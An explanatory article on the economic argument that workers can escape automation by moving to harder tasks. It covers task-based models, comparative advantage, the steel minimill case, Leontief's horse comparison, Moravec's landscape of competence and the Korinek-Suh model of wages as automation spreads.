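# The "move up market" argument: can people stay ahead of automation by moving to harder tasks?

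## What the argument says

The "move up market" argument says that when machines take over some kinds of work, people can keep earning a living by moving to work that is harder to mechanise. It responds to an old worry about machines replacing workers. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1952 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that engines had displaced. Neither prediction had come true by 2016, when Acemoglu and Restrepo reviewed them in *The race between machines and humans*. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the debate because it can do office and professional work in addition to repetitive work.

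Dorothy Vaughan's career shows how well the move can work. In December 1943 Vaughan, a mathematics teacher, took a job at the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, which belonged to the forerunner of NASA. She worked as a "computer" in the segregated West Area Computing unit, where she and other Black women used slide rules and mechanical calculators to turn wind-tunnel and flight readings into figures that engineers could use, as NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan* describes. Demand for human computers later fell and put their jobs at risk, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. When NASA was founded in 1958, it abolished the segregated offices, and Vaughan and many of her colleagues joined a new division for electronic computing. She became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN. But she had run her old unit for nearly a decade, and NASA's *Dorothy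 Vaughan* (2016) records that she sought another management post and never got one. The laboratory had only just desegregated, so discrimination may be a likelier reason than automation.

Economists who study automation break work like hers into tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as reading a scan, stacking a shelf or working through a column of wind-tunnel figures, that a person or a machine might do. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Vaughan's job included calculation, but she also assigned work, advised engineers on who would suit a project and helped to compile a handbook of algebraic methods. An electronic computer could take over the calculation and leave her the rest. The automation frontier separates the tasks that machines do well and cheaply enough to replace people from the tasks that they do not. It "advances" when machines take over more tasks.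 If a machine does a task perfectly but costs ten times the worker's wage, the task stays with the worker.

In these terms the argument has four steps.

1. Machines take over some of the tasks that people do for pay.
2. Other tasks stay on the human side of the frontier, and new ones appear there.
3. The people who lost the automated tasks can do these other tasks.
4. So people go on finding paid work, and their wages hold up.

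Hardly anyone disputes that machines take over tasks, but every later step of the argument is open to challenge. There may not be enough tasks left for everyone, or the new ones may go to different people from those who lost the old ones. The conclusion also combines two claims, that work lasts and that wages last, and either can be true without the other. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain how in *Beyond Job Displacement*. If automation removes the simple tasks from an occupation, the remaining work takes more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When it removes the most complex tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so the occupation can gain workers while its pay tends to fall, even though productivity has gone up.

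### Which way is up

In this argument, moving up means shifting from automated tasks to tasks that are harder for machines. Those tasks may be easy for people, and they may pay less. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software and starts cleaning offices has moved up in this sense, even though her wage has probably dropped.

The copywriter Brian Groh's switch to tree work is hard to class as a move up or down. In *When A.I. Took My Job, I Bought a Chain Saw*, Groh (2025) writes that marketing departments first hired cheaper writers overseas and then turned to AI. He had done much the same himself, dropping a transcriptionist in the Philippines once AI could do her work. When he asked a chatbot how a man with his skills in a small Indiana town could earn money quickly, tree work topped its list. On good days he earned more from it than he ever had from writing, but he was 52, and by the end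 of the year he had injured an elbow and then his back.

*She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) reports that some college graduates are turning to apprenticeships in the skilled trades for job security. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades, sometimes giving something up to do so. News stories like these show that people act on the argument, but they are a poor guide to how many do or how it turns out for them.

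The economist David Autor (2024) proposes that AI could help workers with some foundational training take on higher-stakes decisions now made by doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. He hopes this would bring more people into well-paid work. For this to happen, AI must be good enough to guide, for example, a nurse through a difficult decision, and hospitals must still want the nurse once AI is that good.

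### The objection

Groh wondered what skill he should learn next, "And how long before A.I. could do that, too?" His question raises the main objection to moving up market. People still do some tasks because machines cannot yet do them well and cheaply, but machines keep improving. On this view, machines will eventually do the remaining tasks too, so a worker who moves to one of them only delays being replaced. For example, the former West Computers moved from arithmetic to programming, and AI now writes code.

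Ojomo (2025), *Artificial intelligence and the disruption of work society*, gives a reason to expect AI to break the past pattern of workers moving into new kinds of work. Efosa Ojomo, a researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, a think tank, argues that earlier technologies always left large areas of human work untouched, so farm workers could move to factories and, later, workers could move into services. AI and robots together, he argues, cover the whole range of work, from lifting boxes and cleaning floors to writing code and diagnosing illness. His evidence is thinner for manual work, where he offers a robot that folds clothes at a laundromat in Sacramento and firms that are training others to load dishwashers and make coffee. But his argument requires only that openings disappear faster than new ones emerge, not that machines do everything.

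Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* adds that safe tasks are hard to choose because AI keeps learning as people work with it, so whether it complements or replaces a worker can change. A designer who finds AI very helpful this year can't tell much from that about whether it will replace her next year.

### The steel mills

In business, a firm moves up market when it leaves cheap, low-margin products for more expensive ones. The best-known account of how this can go wrong is the theory of disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School introduced in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1995. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) restates the theory, describing how newcomers start with customers whom the established firms neglect, improve their product, and then move up market themselves while the established firms chase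 their most profitable customers. Christensen's standard example is the American steel industry.

Two kinds of steel mill competed. Integrated mills make steel from iron ore on a huge scale, using a blast furnace and then an oxygen furnace. Minimills are much smaller and melt scrap in electric furnaces. Christensen explained to Lambert (2014) for *Disruptive Genius* that early minimill steel varied so much from batch to batch that it was good only for rebar, the bars that reinforce concrete. Rebar earned the integrated mills very little, so they chose "not to fight but to flee", as Christensen told a business conference (reported by Digital Commerce 360). The minimills then learned to control the metals in the mix and moved on to structural beams and eventually sheet steel. Ojomo (2025) sets out this sequence in *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*. Each retreat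 made sense by itself, because a firm that drops its least profitable product raises its average margin on the rest.

Plant records show that events happened in this order but took longer than the story suggests. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2012), in *Reallocation and Technology*, used census data on American steel plants and found that minimills made 24% of hot-rolled bar in 1977 and 81% in 2002. In hot-rolled sheet, a higher-quality product, their share was only 15% in 1997 but rose substantially after that. Employment in the industry fell from 500,000 in 1960 to 100,000 in 2000, while output fell only from 130 million tons to 110 million. According to Tuck (2026), in *Iron and Steel*, integrated mills accounted for about 28% of American steel by early 2026, and only two companies still ran them.

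The steel story becomes an objection to moving up if people are compared to the integrated mills and machines to the minimills: each move to harder tasks is sensible, but fewer such tasks remain. The comparison deserves some suspicion, though. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, drew on experts' knowledge of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used. Only seven showed all four of the theory's main elements, and in 29 the established firms did not flounder. The integrated steel mills were also in trouble because their managors, while protected by trade barriers, had signed labour contracts with expensive pensions and health care that the mills could not afford once the barriers fell. And the mills did not simply retreat. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that by 2002 they had roughly caught up with the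 minimills in efficiency, largely because production had shifted towards the more efficient integrated plants.

Raynor, a former student of Christensen's, pointed out that disruption had never happened in the hotel industry. Holiday Inn entered the bottom of the market in the 1950s and stayed there. Christensen told Lambert that he and his colleagues took almost five years to work out why. A newcomer can move up only if its product has a "technological core" that its makers can extend to do better things. The electric furnace was such a core. A cheap hotel has none, so it could compete with the Four Seasons only by becoming the same kind of hotel.

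If AI is like steel, with a core that extends from drafting routine letters to running a department, the remaining human tasks are the next to be automated. If some tasks are more like luxury hotels, machines could get very good at easier tasks without ever being able to do these. Ojomo expects AI tools to enter as narrow assistants, then improve and take over the core of how firms work. He concedes that nobody can easily predict how fast.

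### When the machine is better at everything

A mill closes if it cannot sell any product at a profit, but a worker whom machines outperform at every task still has hours to sell. Economists have a standard reason for thinking that someone may buy those hours, based on the difference between absolute and comparative advantage. Having an absolute advantage in a task means being able to do it better or faster than another worker or machine. Having a comparative advantage means giving up less other output to do it than the other would.

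Suppose a firm has one machine and one clerk, and two tasks, checking invoices and resolving complaints.

| | Invoices per hour | Complaints per hour | Invoices given up per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Clerk | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The machine has the absolute advantage in both tasks. It is fifteen times as fast as the clerk with invoices and three times as fast with complaints. But handling one complaint takes the machine as long as processing ten invoices, while it takes the clerk only as long as processing two, so the clerk has the comparative advantage in complaints.

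Suppose the firm must resolve six complaints an hour. If the machine resolves all six, that takes it the full hour, and the clerk checks four invoices. If the clerk resolves two of the complaints, the machine resolves the other four in forty minutes and checks twenty invoices in the remaining twenty minutes. The firm still resolves six complaints but checks twenty invoices instead of four, because the slower worker does the task at which her disadvantage is smallest.

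An hour of the clerk's time saves twenty minutes of machine time, so a firm that can rent more machine time will pay her no more than those twenty minutes cost. If machine time costs $90 an hour, she can earn at most $30 an hour. If the price falls to $3, she can earn at most $1, though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is work for her to do, but whether she can live on the wage depends on the price of machine time and on what a dollar buys by then.

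Cheap machines also make other things cheap, which helps workers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues from this effect and from economic bottlenecks that workers as a group do far better if AI is vastly superior at the jobs it takes over than if it is slightly superior. The argument does not assume that AI replaces all human labour in the near or medium term, so it is less reassuring for a clerk in a world where that has happened.

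In an overview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil attributes the sharp disagreement among forecasters to several unknowns, including how fast AI will progress, how quickly it will spread through the economy and how well it can substitute for people. People take one of three positions, depending on how they judge these unknowns. Some hold that people can keep moving up because there will always be enough tasks, old or new, that machines can't do. Others hold that machines will eventually reach every task, as in the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of a flood rising over a landscape, so moving up only delays the end of most paid work. A third group holds that people will keep paid work even if machines can do everything, because machine capacity will stay scarce enough, or valuable enough in other uses, for human labor to be worth paying for.

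## The case that people can keep moving to new work

### Workers and horses

Anyone who thinks that workers can keep moving up has to explain why machines will not replace them as they replaced horses. Leontief, who had first made this comparison three decades earlier, returned to it in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reposted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He thought that expecting displaced workers to find jobs in another industry, perhaps after retraining, as many economists did, was no sounder than assuming that horses no longer needed in transport and farming must have had some other productive use. He also argued that accepting lower pay would not save workers' jobs. Feeding horses less might have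 delayed the switch to tractors, but tractors could go on improving, while horses need a minimum amount of food.

Horses looked safe from machines for a long time. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses*, the number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach. Growing cities needed horses to pull cabs and omnibuses. After cars and tractors arrived, the number of horses fell to three million by 1960. The decline took decades. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor.

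Leontief was writing in the early 1980s, when American unemployment passed 10%, and he feared that each recession was leaving it higher than the last. The blog Conversable Economist (2016) notes that the rate has since fallen to 5.5% or lower several times. This counts against him, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep finding work, since horses had an equally good record in 1915, before machines replaced most of them. Edwards (2026) reported that two Goldman Sachs analysts tried in January 2026 to work out whether people can keep moving to new work.

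Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex activities. In the late nineteenth century, railways replaced stagecoaches, steamboats replaced sailing boats, and cranes replaced dock workers. The same changes created work for engineers, machinists, repairers and conductors, and for the managers and financiers who ran the new companies. Horses got some new work too, such as pulling omnibuses, but it was still pulling, which engines could also do.

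### A line of tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) builds a mathematical model around this answer. The model arranges all the tasks in an economy along a line, from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always one. Firms combine these tasks to produce everything the economy makes. Capital (machines and software) can do the tasks up to some point I on the line, and only people can do the rest.

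In the model, a unit of capital produces the same amount in every task it can do. A worker produces γ(i) units an hour in task i, and γ(i) is higher for newer tasks, so people have a larger advantage over machines in those tasks.

Firms use a worker or a machine for each task, whichever is cheaper. If the hourly wage is W and a unit of capital rents for R, then producing one unit of task i costs W/γ(i) with a worker and R with a machine. The machine is cheaper when γ(i) is less than W/R. So firms use a machine for a task only if engineers have found a way to automate it and the wage is high enough to make the machine cheaper.

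Suppose that there are five tasks and that a machine can produce a unit of any of them for $10.

| Task | Units a worker makes per hour | Cost per unit at a wage of $24 | Cost per unit at a wage of $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 1 | $24 | $18 |
| B | 2 | $12 | $9 |
| C | 3 | $8 | $6 |
| D | 4 | $6 | $4.50 |
| E (newest) | 6 | $4 | $3 |

At a wage of $24, machines are cheaper for tasks A and B. People keep the other three tasks, even if engineers know how to automate them.

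New technology can change this economy in two ways. Engineers can automate another task, which moves I up the line. Or someone can invent a new task, which enters at the top, moving N up, and replaces the oldest task at the bottom.

Automating a task both lowers and raises demand for workers. The people who did the task lose it, which economists call the displacement effect. But production also gets cheaper, so people can buy more, and firms need more workers for the tasks that machines don't do. This is the productivity effect, and it is larger when the machine saves more money. If a worker on $24 an hour does task B for $12 a unit, a machine that does it for $10 saves only $2 a unit, so it displaces people but hardly makes production cheaper. A machine that did it for $1 would save $11 and raise demand for workers elsewhere much more. When the saving is small, wages can fall even though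 the economy produces more, whereas in most earlier economic models better technology always raised wages.

Automation reduces the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, even when the productivity effect is large. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, argue that this is because automation raises output per worker more than wages. The labour share recovers only if people get new tasks, which raise demand for labour. This is called the reinstatement effect. Whether workers as a group do well therefore depends on how fast automation advances (I) compared with the creation of new tasks (N).

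### Why automation might slow itself down

Nothing in the model as described so far keeps the two in step, and it is very unlikely that they matched each other for a century by chance. In the full version, inventors choose what to work on according to what pays, which links the two.

Automation can lower wages, which gives inventors a reason to create new tasks for people instead of automating more of the existing ones. Suppose that machines take over task A. The people who did it compete for the remaining work, and the wage falls from $24 to $18. An inventor has been planning a machine that would do task B for $10 a unit. At the old wage a worker did it for $12, so the machine would have saved a firm $2 a unit. At the new wage a worker does it for $9, so nobody would buy the machine. Task E, which needs people, now costs a dollar less per unit to produce, so inventing more tasks like it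 is more profitable than before.

If this correction is strong enough, the economy settles into balanced growth, in which I and N move up at the same pace and the labour share holds steady. A burst of automation lowers the labour share, then sets off the response that restores it. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this may be why Keynes and Leontief turned out to be wrong. But in *The Race between man and machine* (2018), a short brief on the same work, they say there is "no guarantee" that the effect is powerful enough.

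The correction fails if machines become cheap enough. Suppose the cost of a machine-made unit in the example falls from $10 to $2. At a wage of $18 an hour, even task E costs $3 a unit with a worker, so machines are cheaper at every task. A worker could keep task E only by accepting less than $12 an hour, and that ceiling falls with the price of machines, as it did for the clerk who handled complaints. This is Leontief's point about the oats. In the model, if the long-run price of capital is low enough relative to wages, every task ends up automated, including the new ones.

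The economy's recovery from automation can also fail if automation becomes permanently easier to invent. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish this lasting change from a run of new automation technologies. The economy recovers from the run because inventors still face the same choice between automating tasks and creating new ones. After a lasting change, it settles at a new balance that is worse for workers. They did not claim to know which was happening in 2016. AI could well be the second kind, since a system that helps engineers automate one task may help them automate the next, and it may not make new tasks for people equally easy to invent.

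Firms may also automate more than is good for the economy. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because their employer pays extra to keep them. Suppose a worker does task B for $24 an hour but could earn only $18 in another job. At two units an hour, the worker costs the firm $12 a unit, so the firm rents the machine for $10 a unit. But the worker's time is worth only $18 an hour to the rest of the economy, or $9 a unit. Automating saves the firm $2 a unit but costs the economy an extra $1.

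Even if growth is balanced in the long run, some workers may do badly on the way there. When workers differ in skill, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that inequality can rise when machines take over simple tasks, and also when new tasks appear, because skilled workers are usually better placed to do them. Less skilled workers benefit later, if the new tasks become standardised enough for them to do. In the model this can take a long time, which matters a great deal to someone who has just lost a job.

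### Knowing more than we can tell

The model includes a limit to what machines can do but does not explain what sets it. Before AI, the best explanation was the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph or ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) describes how this limited automation. Conventional computer programs follow explicit rules, so programmers could automate routine tasks whose rules someone could write down, such as bookkeeping, but struggled with work that people do by judgement or feel, such as choosing a cancer patient's treatment or cleaning a cluttered room. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox.

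AI weakens this protection because it learns from examples and does not need anyone to write down the rules. Autor accepts this and says AI can help make the kind of expert judgements that earlier computers could not. So he instead bases his case for human work on how tools affect the people who use them.

A nail gun saves a roofer time but is dangerous for an amateur to use. Autor imagines using a video to replace the fuse box in his old house. The video is free and accurate, but his fuse box will not quite match the one shown, and he lacks the training to handle unexpected problems. An electrician could use the same video to do something new. If AI is like the video, it lets trained people do more with what they know.

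Tools can also make expertise worthless. Autor's example is London's taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the city's streets and now compete with anyone who has a phone. Radar and two-way radio had the opposite effect on air traffic controllers, whose job could hardly exist without them. Phones supply the knowledge of the streets that taxi drivers were selling, while radar and radio give controllers the information they need to make the decisions they are paid for.

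Autor's example of workers moving up on a large scale is American nurse practitioners, nurses with an extra degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic medical records helped them make better decisions, but the main causes of the growth were institutional. In the 1960s nurses and doctors who saw a shortage of physicians set up training programmes, and supporters then fought the American Medical Association to change the rules on who could practise. The example is good evidence that work once reserved for doctors can pass to a larger group of people, but much weaker evidence that AI will bring this about.

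The experiments that Autor cites do involve AI. In one, an AI tool raised productivity at a customer service operation by about 14%, and new agents reached the level of experienced ones in three months instead of ten. In another, professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks took 40% less time, and the weakest writers with ChatGPT caught up with the median writer without it. But when researchers gave radiologists an AI tool that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, their diagnoses got no better. They often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor concludes that they need training in how to use it.

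These studies measured how well people worked with AI over a short period, so they could not show whether employers would still want those people once the AI improved. The radiology result is also a problem for Autor's argument. If doctors make poor use of a tool that is better than most of them, a hospital might train the doctors, or it might let the tool read the scans alone.

Autor also expects rich countries to run short of workers before they run short of jobs, because birth rates have fallen and the people who will turn thirty in 2053 are already alive. That is a good reason to expect job openings over the next few decades, as long as machines do not fill them. He concedes that no economic law makes new work keep pace with automation, and that recent evidence suggests automation is ahead.

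### Where the saved dollar goes

In *You are not a horse*, Brian Albrecht (2026), chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, considers the horse comparison in terms of spending. When AI does something more cheaply, buyers spend the money they save on something else. Albrecht asks what would have to be true for none of that money to reach a worker.

He borrows the answer from Leontief, who won his Nobel prize for a method of tracing how industries buy from one another. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck. Demand for human labour depends on total spending, how people divide it among products, and how much human work each product's supply chain uses. For demand to reach zero, every step in every product's supply chain would have to lose its workers. Horses were much easier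 to displace because they did only a few kinds of work.

Spending has moved towards human work before. In 1929 most American consumer spending went on goods, and today about two-thirds goes on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. Albrecht cites a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that attributes more than 75% of the shift to rising incomes, which suggests that people want more services as they get richer, whatever happens to prices. If people had instead simply bought more of whatever got cheaper, cheap AI products would attract more spending. It is unclear whether people will still want humans to provide their services, because in the past there was usually no alternative.

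Albrecht's evidence on software is less convincing. American industries that buy the most software pay out 67% of their value added to workers, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. He takes this as a sign that heavy automation leaves plenty for people to do. But firms with many office workers buy a lot of software for them to use, so the figures may be weak evidence of how software affects jobs.

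Albrecht then considers an extreme case in which AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and the remaining 15% of spending goes on things like elder care, surgery and live performance, where human labour makes up at least 30% of the cost. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all spending. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the 15% surviving. If workers now get about 60% of national income, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold before 4.5% of it paid them as much in total as they earn today.

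Albrecht is right that workers' pay can rise even as their share of a growing economy shrinks. But he makes his case too easy by defining the fate of horses as zero demand, when America still had three million horses in 1960. Leontief claimed that people would stop being the most important factor of production, and he would be right if their share fell to 4.5%.

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that even spending on human services would hold up. Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market, but its share fell below 20% as Diet Coke, Cherry Coke, energy drinks and other products arrived, which could happen without people liking Coca-Cola any less. Similarly, AI could keep inventing products that draw buyers away from human services. Albrecht replies that this would have to happen in every kind of human service at once. He also points to experiments in which people paid extra for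 art that others could not have, with a premium of 44% for work by a person and 21% for work by AI. The experiments show a real preference, but a preference for exclusive art is weak evidence that people would pay for a human accountant.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw a gap in the argument that unlimited wants will keep creating work for people. People wanted far more transport in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but horses gained nothing from it. More spending helps workers only where buyers want a person, or where a machine cannot do the job. They put most weight on work such as hospitality, teaching and therapy, where much of what customers pay for is contact with another person.

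### Are people better at new tasks?

Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer to Leontief depends on people doing better at new tasks than at old ones. They assume this rather than derive it, by having γ(i) rise along the line of tasks. They also assume that people do new tasks at first, because nobody has yet found a way to automate them.

The example shows how heavily the argument depends on these two assumptions. If a worker produced one unit of task E an hour, as in task A, instead of six, a unit would cost $24 by hand and $10 by machine. People would then do the task only as long as no machine could. If a machine could do it from the day it appeared, inventing the task would not increase the demand for labour.

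In remarks reported by HRM Online, the economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "superiority myth" for the belief that people will be best at the new tasks. Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. Susskind agrees that technology creates more work, but objects that machines might do it. Satellite navigation makes human drivers better today, but in a driverless car the same software helps the machine. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Susskind proposes that we start by assuming machines will take over more and more tasks, unpredictably but relentlessly, with no fixed boundary.

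Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, recalls that economists at the end of the twentieth century generally believed new technology benefits all workers, though some far more than others. Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped that assumption, since automation can cut wages in their model. Their assumption about new tasks may also be too optimistic.

Defenders can point out that the model doesn't guarantee people will keep finding work, because it includes the case where machines do everything. The assumption is an empirical claim, and it has mostly held so far. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that occupations with new job titles account for about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2007. The assumption is also weaker than it sounds, since people need only a comparative advantage in new tasks, as the clerk had in complaints, provided machines are expensive enough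 for that advantage to matter.

There is also reason to expect this, because when a task is new, nobody has written the rules that a conventional program would need, and there are few examples for an AI system to learn from. People can still work out a method by trial and error, and a machine can later learn from the records they leave. Each task would then pass to machines in time, while people moved on to newer ones. Albrecht adds that even once a machine can do a task, firms must still reorganise around it, win customers' trust and settle who is liable for mistakes. These changes take time in organisations such as hospitals.

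This defence was strong when computers could do only what programmers spelled out. It is weaker against AI that can apply what it learned from old tasks to new ones. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled an economy in which people have no built-in advantage at new tasks. Workers need each new task to stay with people long enough to be worth learning. If a task takes two years to learn and machines take it over after eighteen months, training for it is a waste of time, even if many more such tasks are on the way.

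## The case that machines will reach every task

If machines take over each new task soon after people learn it, people may run out of tasks to move to. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how this could happen.

### A rising flood

Moravec imagined a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. People live on the peaks, since almost everyone can walk, catch a ball and hold a conversation. The lower ground takes effort to reach, and few people work there. Computers are like water slowly flooding the land. By the middle of the twentieth century the water was driving human calculators, such as the women of West Area Computing, out of the lowlands. By 1998 it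 had reached the foothills. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, the year before. At that rate, Moravec thought, the water would cover the peaks by about 2048.

Height in this landscape stands for the amount of computation a machine needs to do a task, which people judge badly. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Moravec observed that computers could play checkers as well as an adult but could hardly see and move as well as a one-year-old. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, arguing that the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement carry about a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that, in his words, "we make the difficult look easy". They find arithmetic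 hard because they have had so little time to get good at it.

This matters to anyone deciding which job to move to. The bookkeeper who turned to cleaning offices has moved from work that is easy for machines to work that is near the hardest for them. If she had spent years retraining as an actuary, her new work might have been only slightly harder for machines than bookkeeping.

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill is hard for machines when it is very old and mattered so much to survival and reproduction that natural selection kept improving it. Age alone is not enough, because computers exchange information far faster than people do even though basic communication is also very old. Long, strong selection leaves people with similar ability, and people tend to call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well. Erdil therefore expects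 machines to take over tasks sooner when the best people far outdo the typical person at them, as in mathematical research, software engineering and composing music. He expects plumbing, car repair and surgery to be automated later.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the *Fact checking* essay, doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. He argues that nobody has tested it, and that researchers see the pattern because they mostly study tasks that fit it. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting hit songs is hard for both, but neither task gets much attention. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a problem that was hard for machines until performance improved sharply around 2012. If he is right, nobody can predict which tasks machines will master next from how hard the tasks feel. This is a bigger problem for workers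 deciding which tasks to move to than for Moravec's forecast, which requires machines to keep improving but doesn't depend on the order in which they master tasks.

### How much computing the peaks need

Moravec got his dates by estimating the computing power of the brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

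Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue did the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is loose, because nobody knows the right fraction.

Moravec had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting it at one trillion operations a second in the 1970s, ten trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusual, highly optimised structure and a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got a figure a hundred times higher.

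Both men's numbers fall within the range of later estimates. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He found anything from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion arithmetic operations a second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion would be enough. Erdil's range lies inside Carlsmith's and is about what a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, can perform.

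The highest number in Carlsmith's range is ten thousand times the lowest, but that moves the date by only about 27 years if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recalls that Ray Kurzweil did a similar calculation in 1999 and predicted human-level AI for 2029. The essay contrasts this approach with forecasts that start from what computers cannot yet do, which had gone wrong, for example when Frey and Osborne assumed in 2013 that programmers would have to plan for every contingency.

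### Why new tasks may not help

Moravec's conclusion requires the landscape to have a highest point. There is reason to think it does, because a brain has a finite number of cells working at a finite speed, which limits how complex a task it can do. Complexity here means how much computation a machine needs for the task. If machines keep getting more capable, they will eventually pass that limit, and people will have no harder tasks to move to.

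Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, makes the same case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which economists define as AI that can do every task people can do. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that neural networks, the basis of modern AI, can approximate any function to any desired accuracy, given enough resources and data. If AI can solve every problem that brains can solve, Korinek asks, "why should human labor have a special status in our economic system?" He expects robots that can do any physical task to arrive after AGI, which may help design them.

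Acemoglu and Restrepo would reply that people keep inventing new, harder tasks. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that most "new" tasks are new combinations of much smaller old ones, which they call atomistic tasks. Their example is writing prompts, the instructions that people give to AI systems. It became an occupation only when there were chatbots to instruct, but a prompt writer has to work out what someone wants, put it into words and judge the result, and people did all of that long before computers existed. A machine that can do these smaller tasks could do the new occupation from the day it appears, so people would never get the head start that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume.

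### A model of the race

Korinek and Suh built a model to find out what this would do to wages. They rank tasks by complexity, and the distribution Φ gives the share of tasks at or below each level. Machines can do every task up to a complexity of I, the automation index, which grows exponentially, as computing power has. Φ(I) is therefore the share of tasks that machines can do. People can do every task, and a worker and a machine produce the same amount in any task that both can do.

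The economy needs all its tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0.2, more of one does very little to make up for a shortage of another, much as a restaurant short of cooks gains little from hiring more waiters.

Labour is scarce, and a worker earns more than a machine, as long as each task that only people can do has fewer workers than each automated task has machines. As automation spreads, machines cover more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Once there are as many workers per task as machines per task, labour stops being scarce, and workers earn the same as machines from then on. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital (machines) and L is the amount of labour.

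One of their illustrations has ten machines for every worker and σ = 0.2. If a worker or a machine produces one unit, and φ stands for the automated share of tasks, output per worker is

Y = [φ⁵/10⁴ + (1 − φ)⁵]^(−1/4)

and the wage is [Y(1 − φ)]⁵. The table applies this to an economy with 100 kinds of task, 100 workers and 1,000 machines.

| Tasks automated | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
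|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 10/11 (about 91%) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, automation is very good for workers. When machines do half the tasks, the 100 workers concentrate on the other 50 and produce twice as much of each. Machines are plentiful, so human labor limits output, and nearly all the gains go to wages. The wage peaks at about 6.8, when machines do about 82% of tasks.

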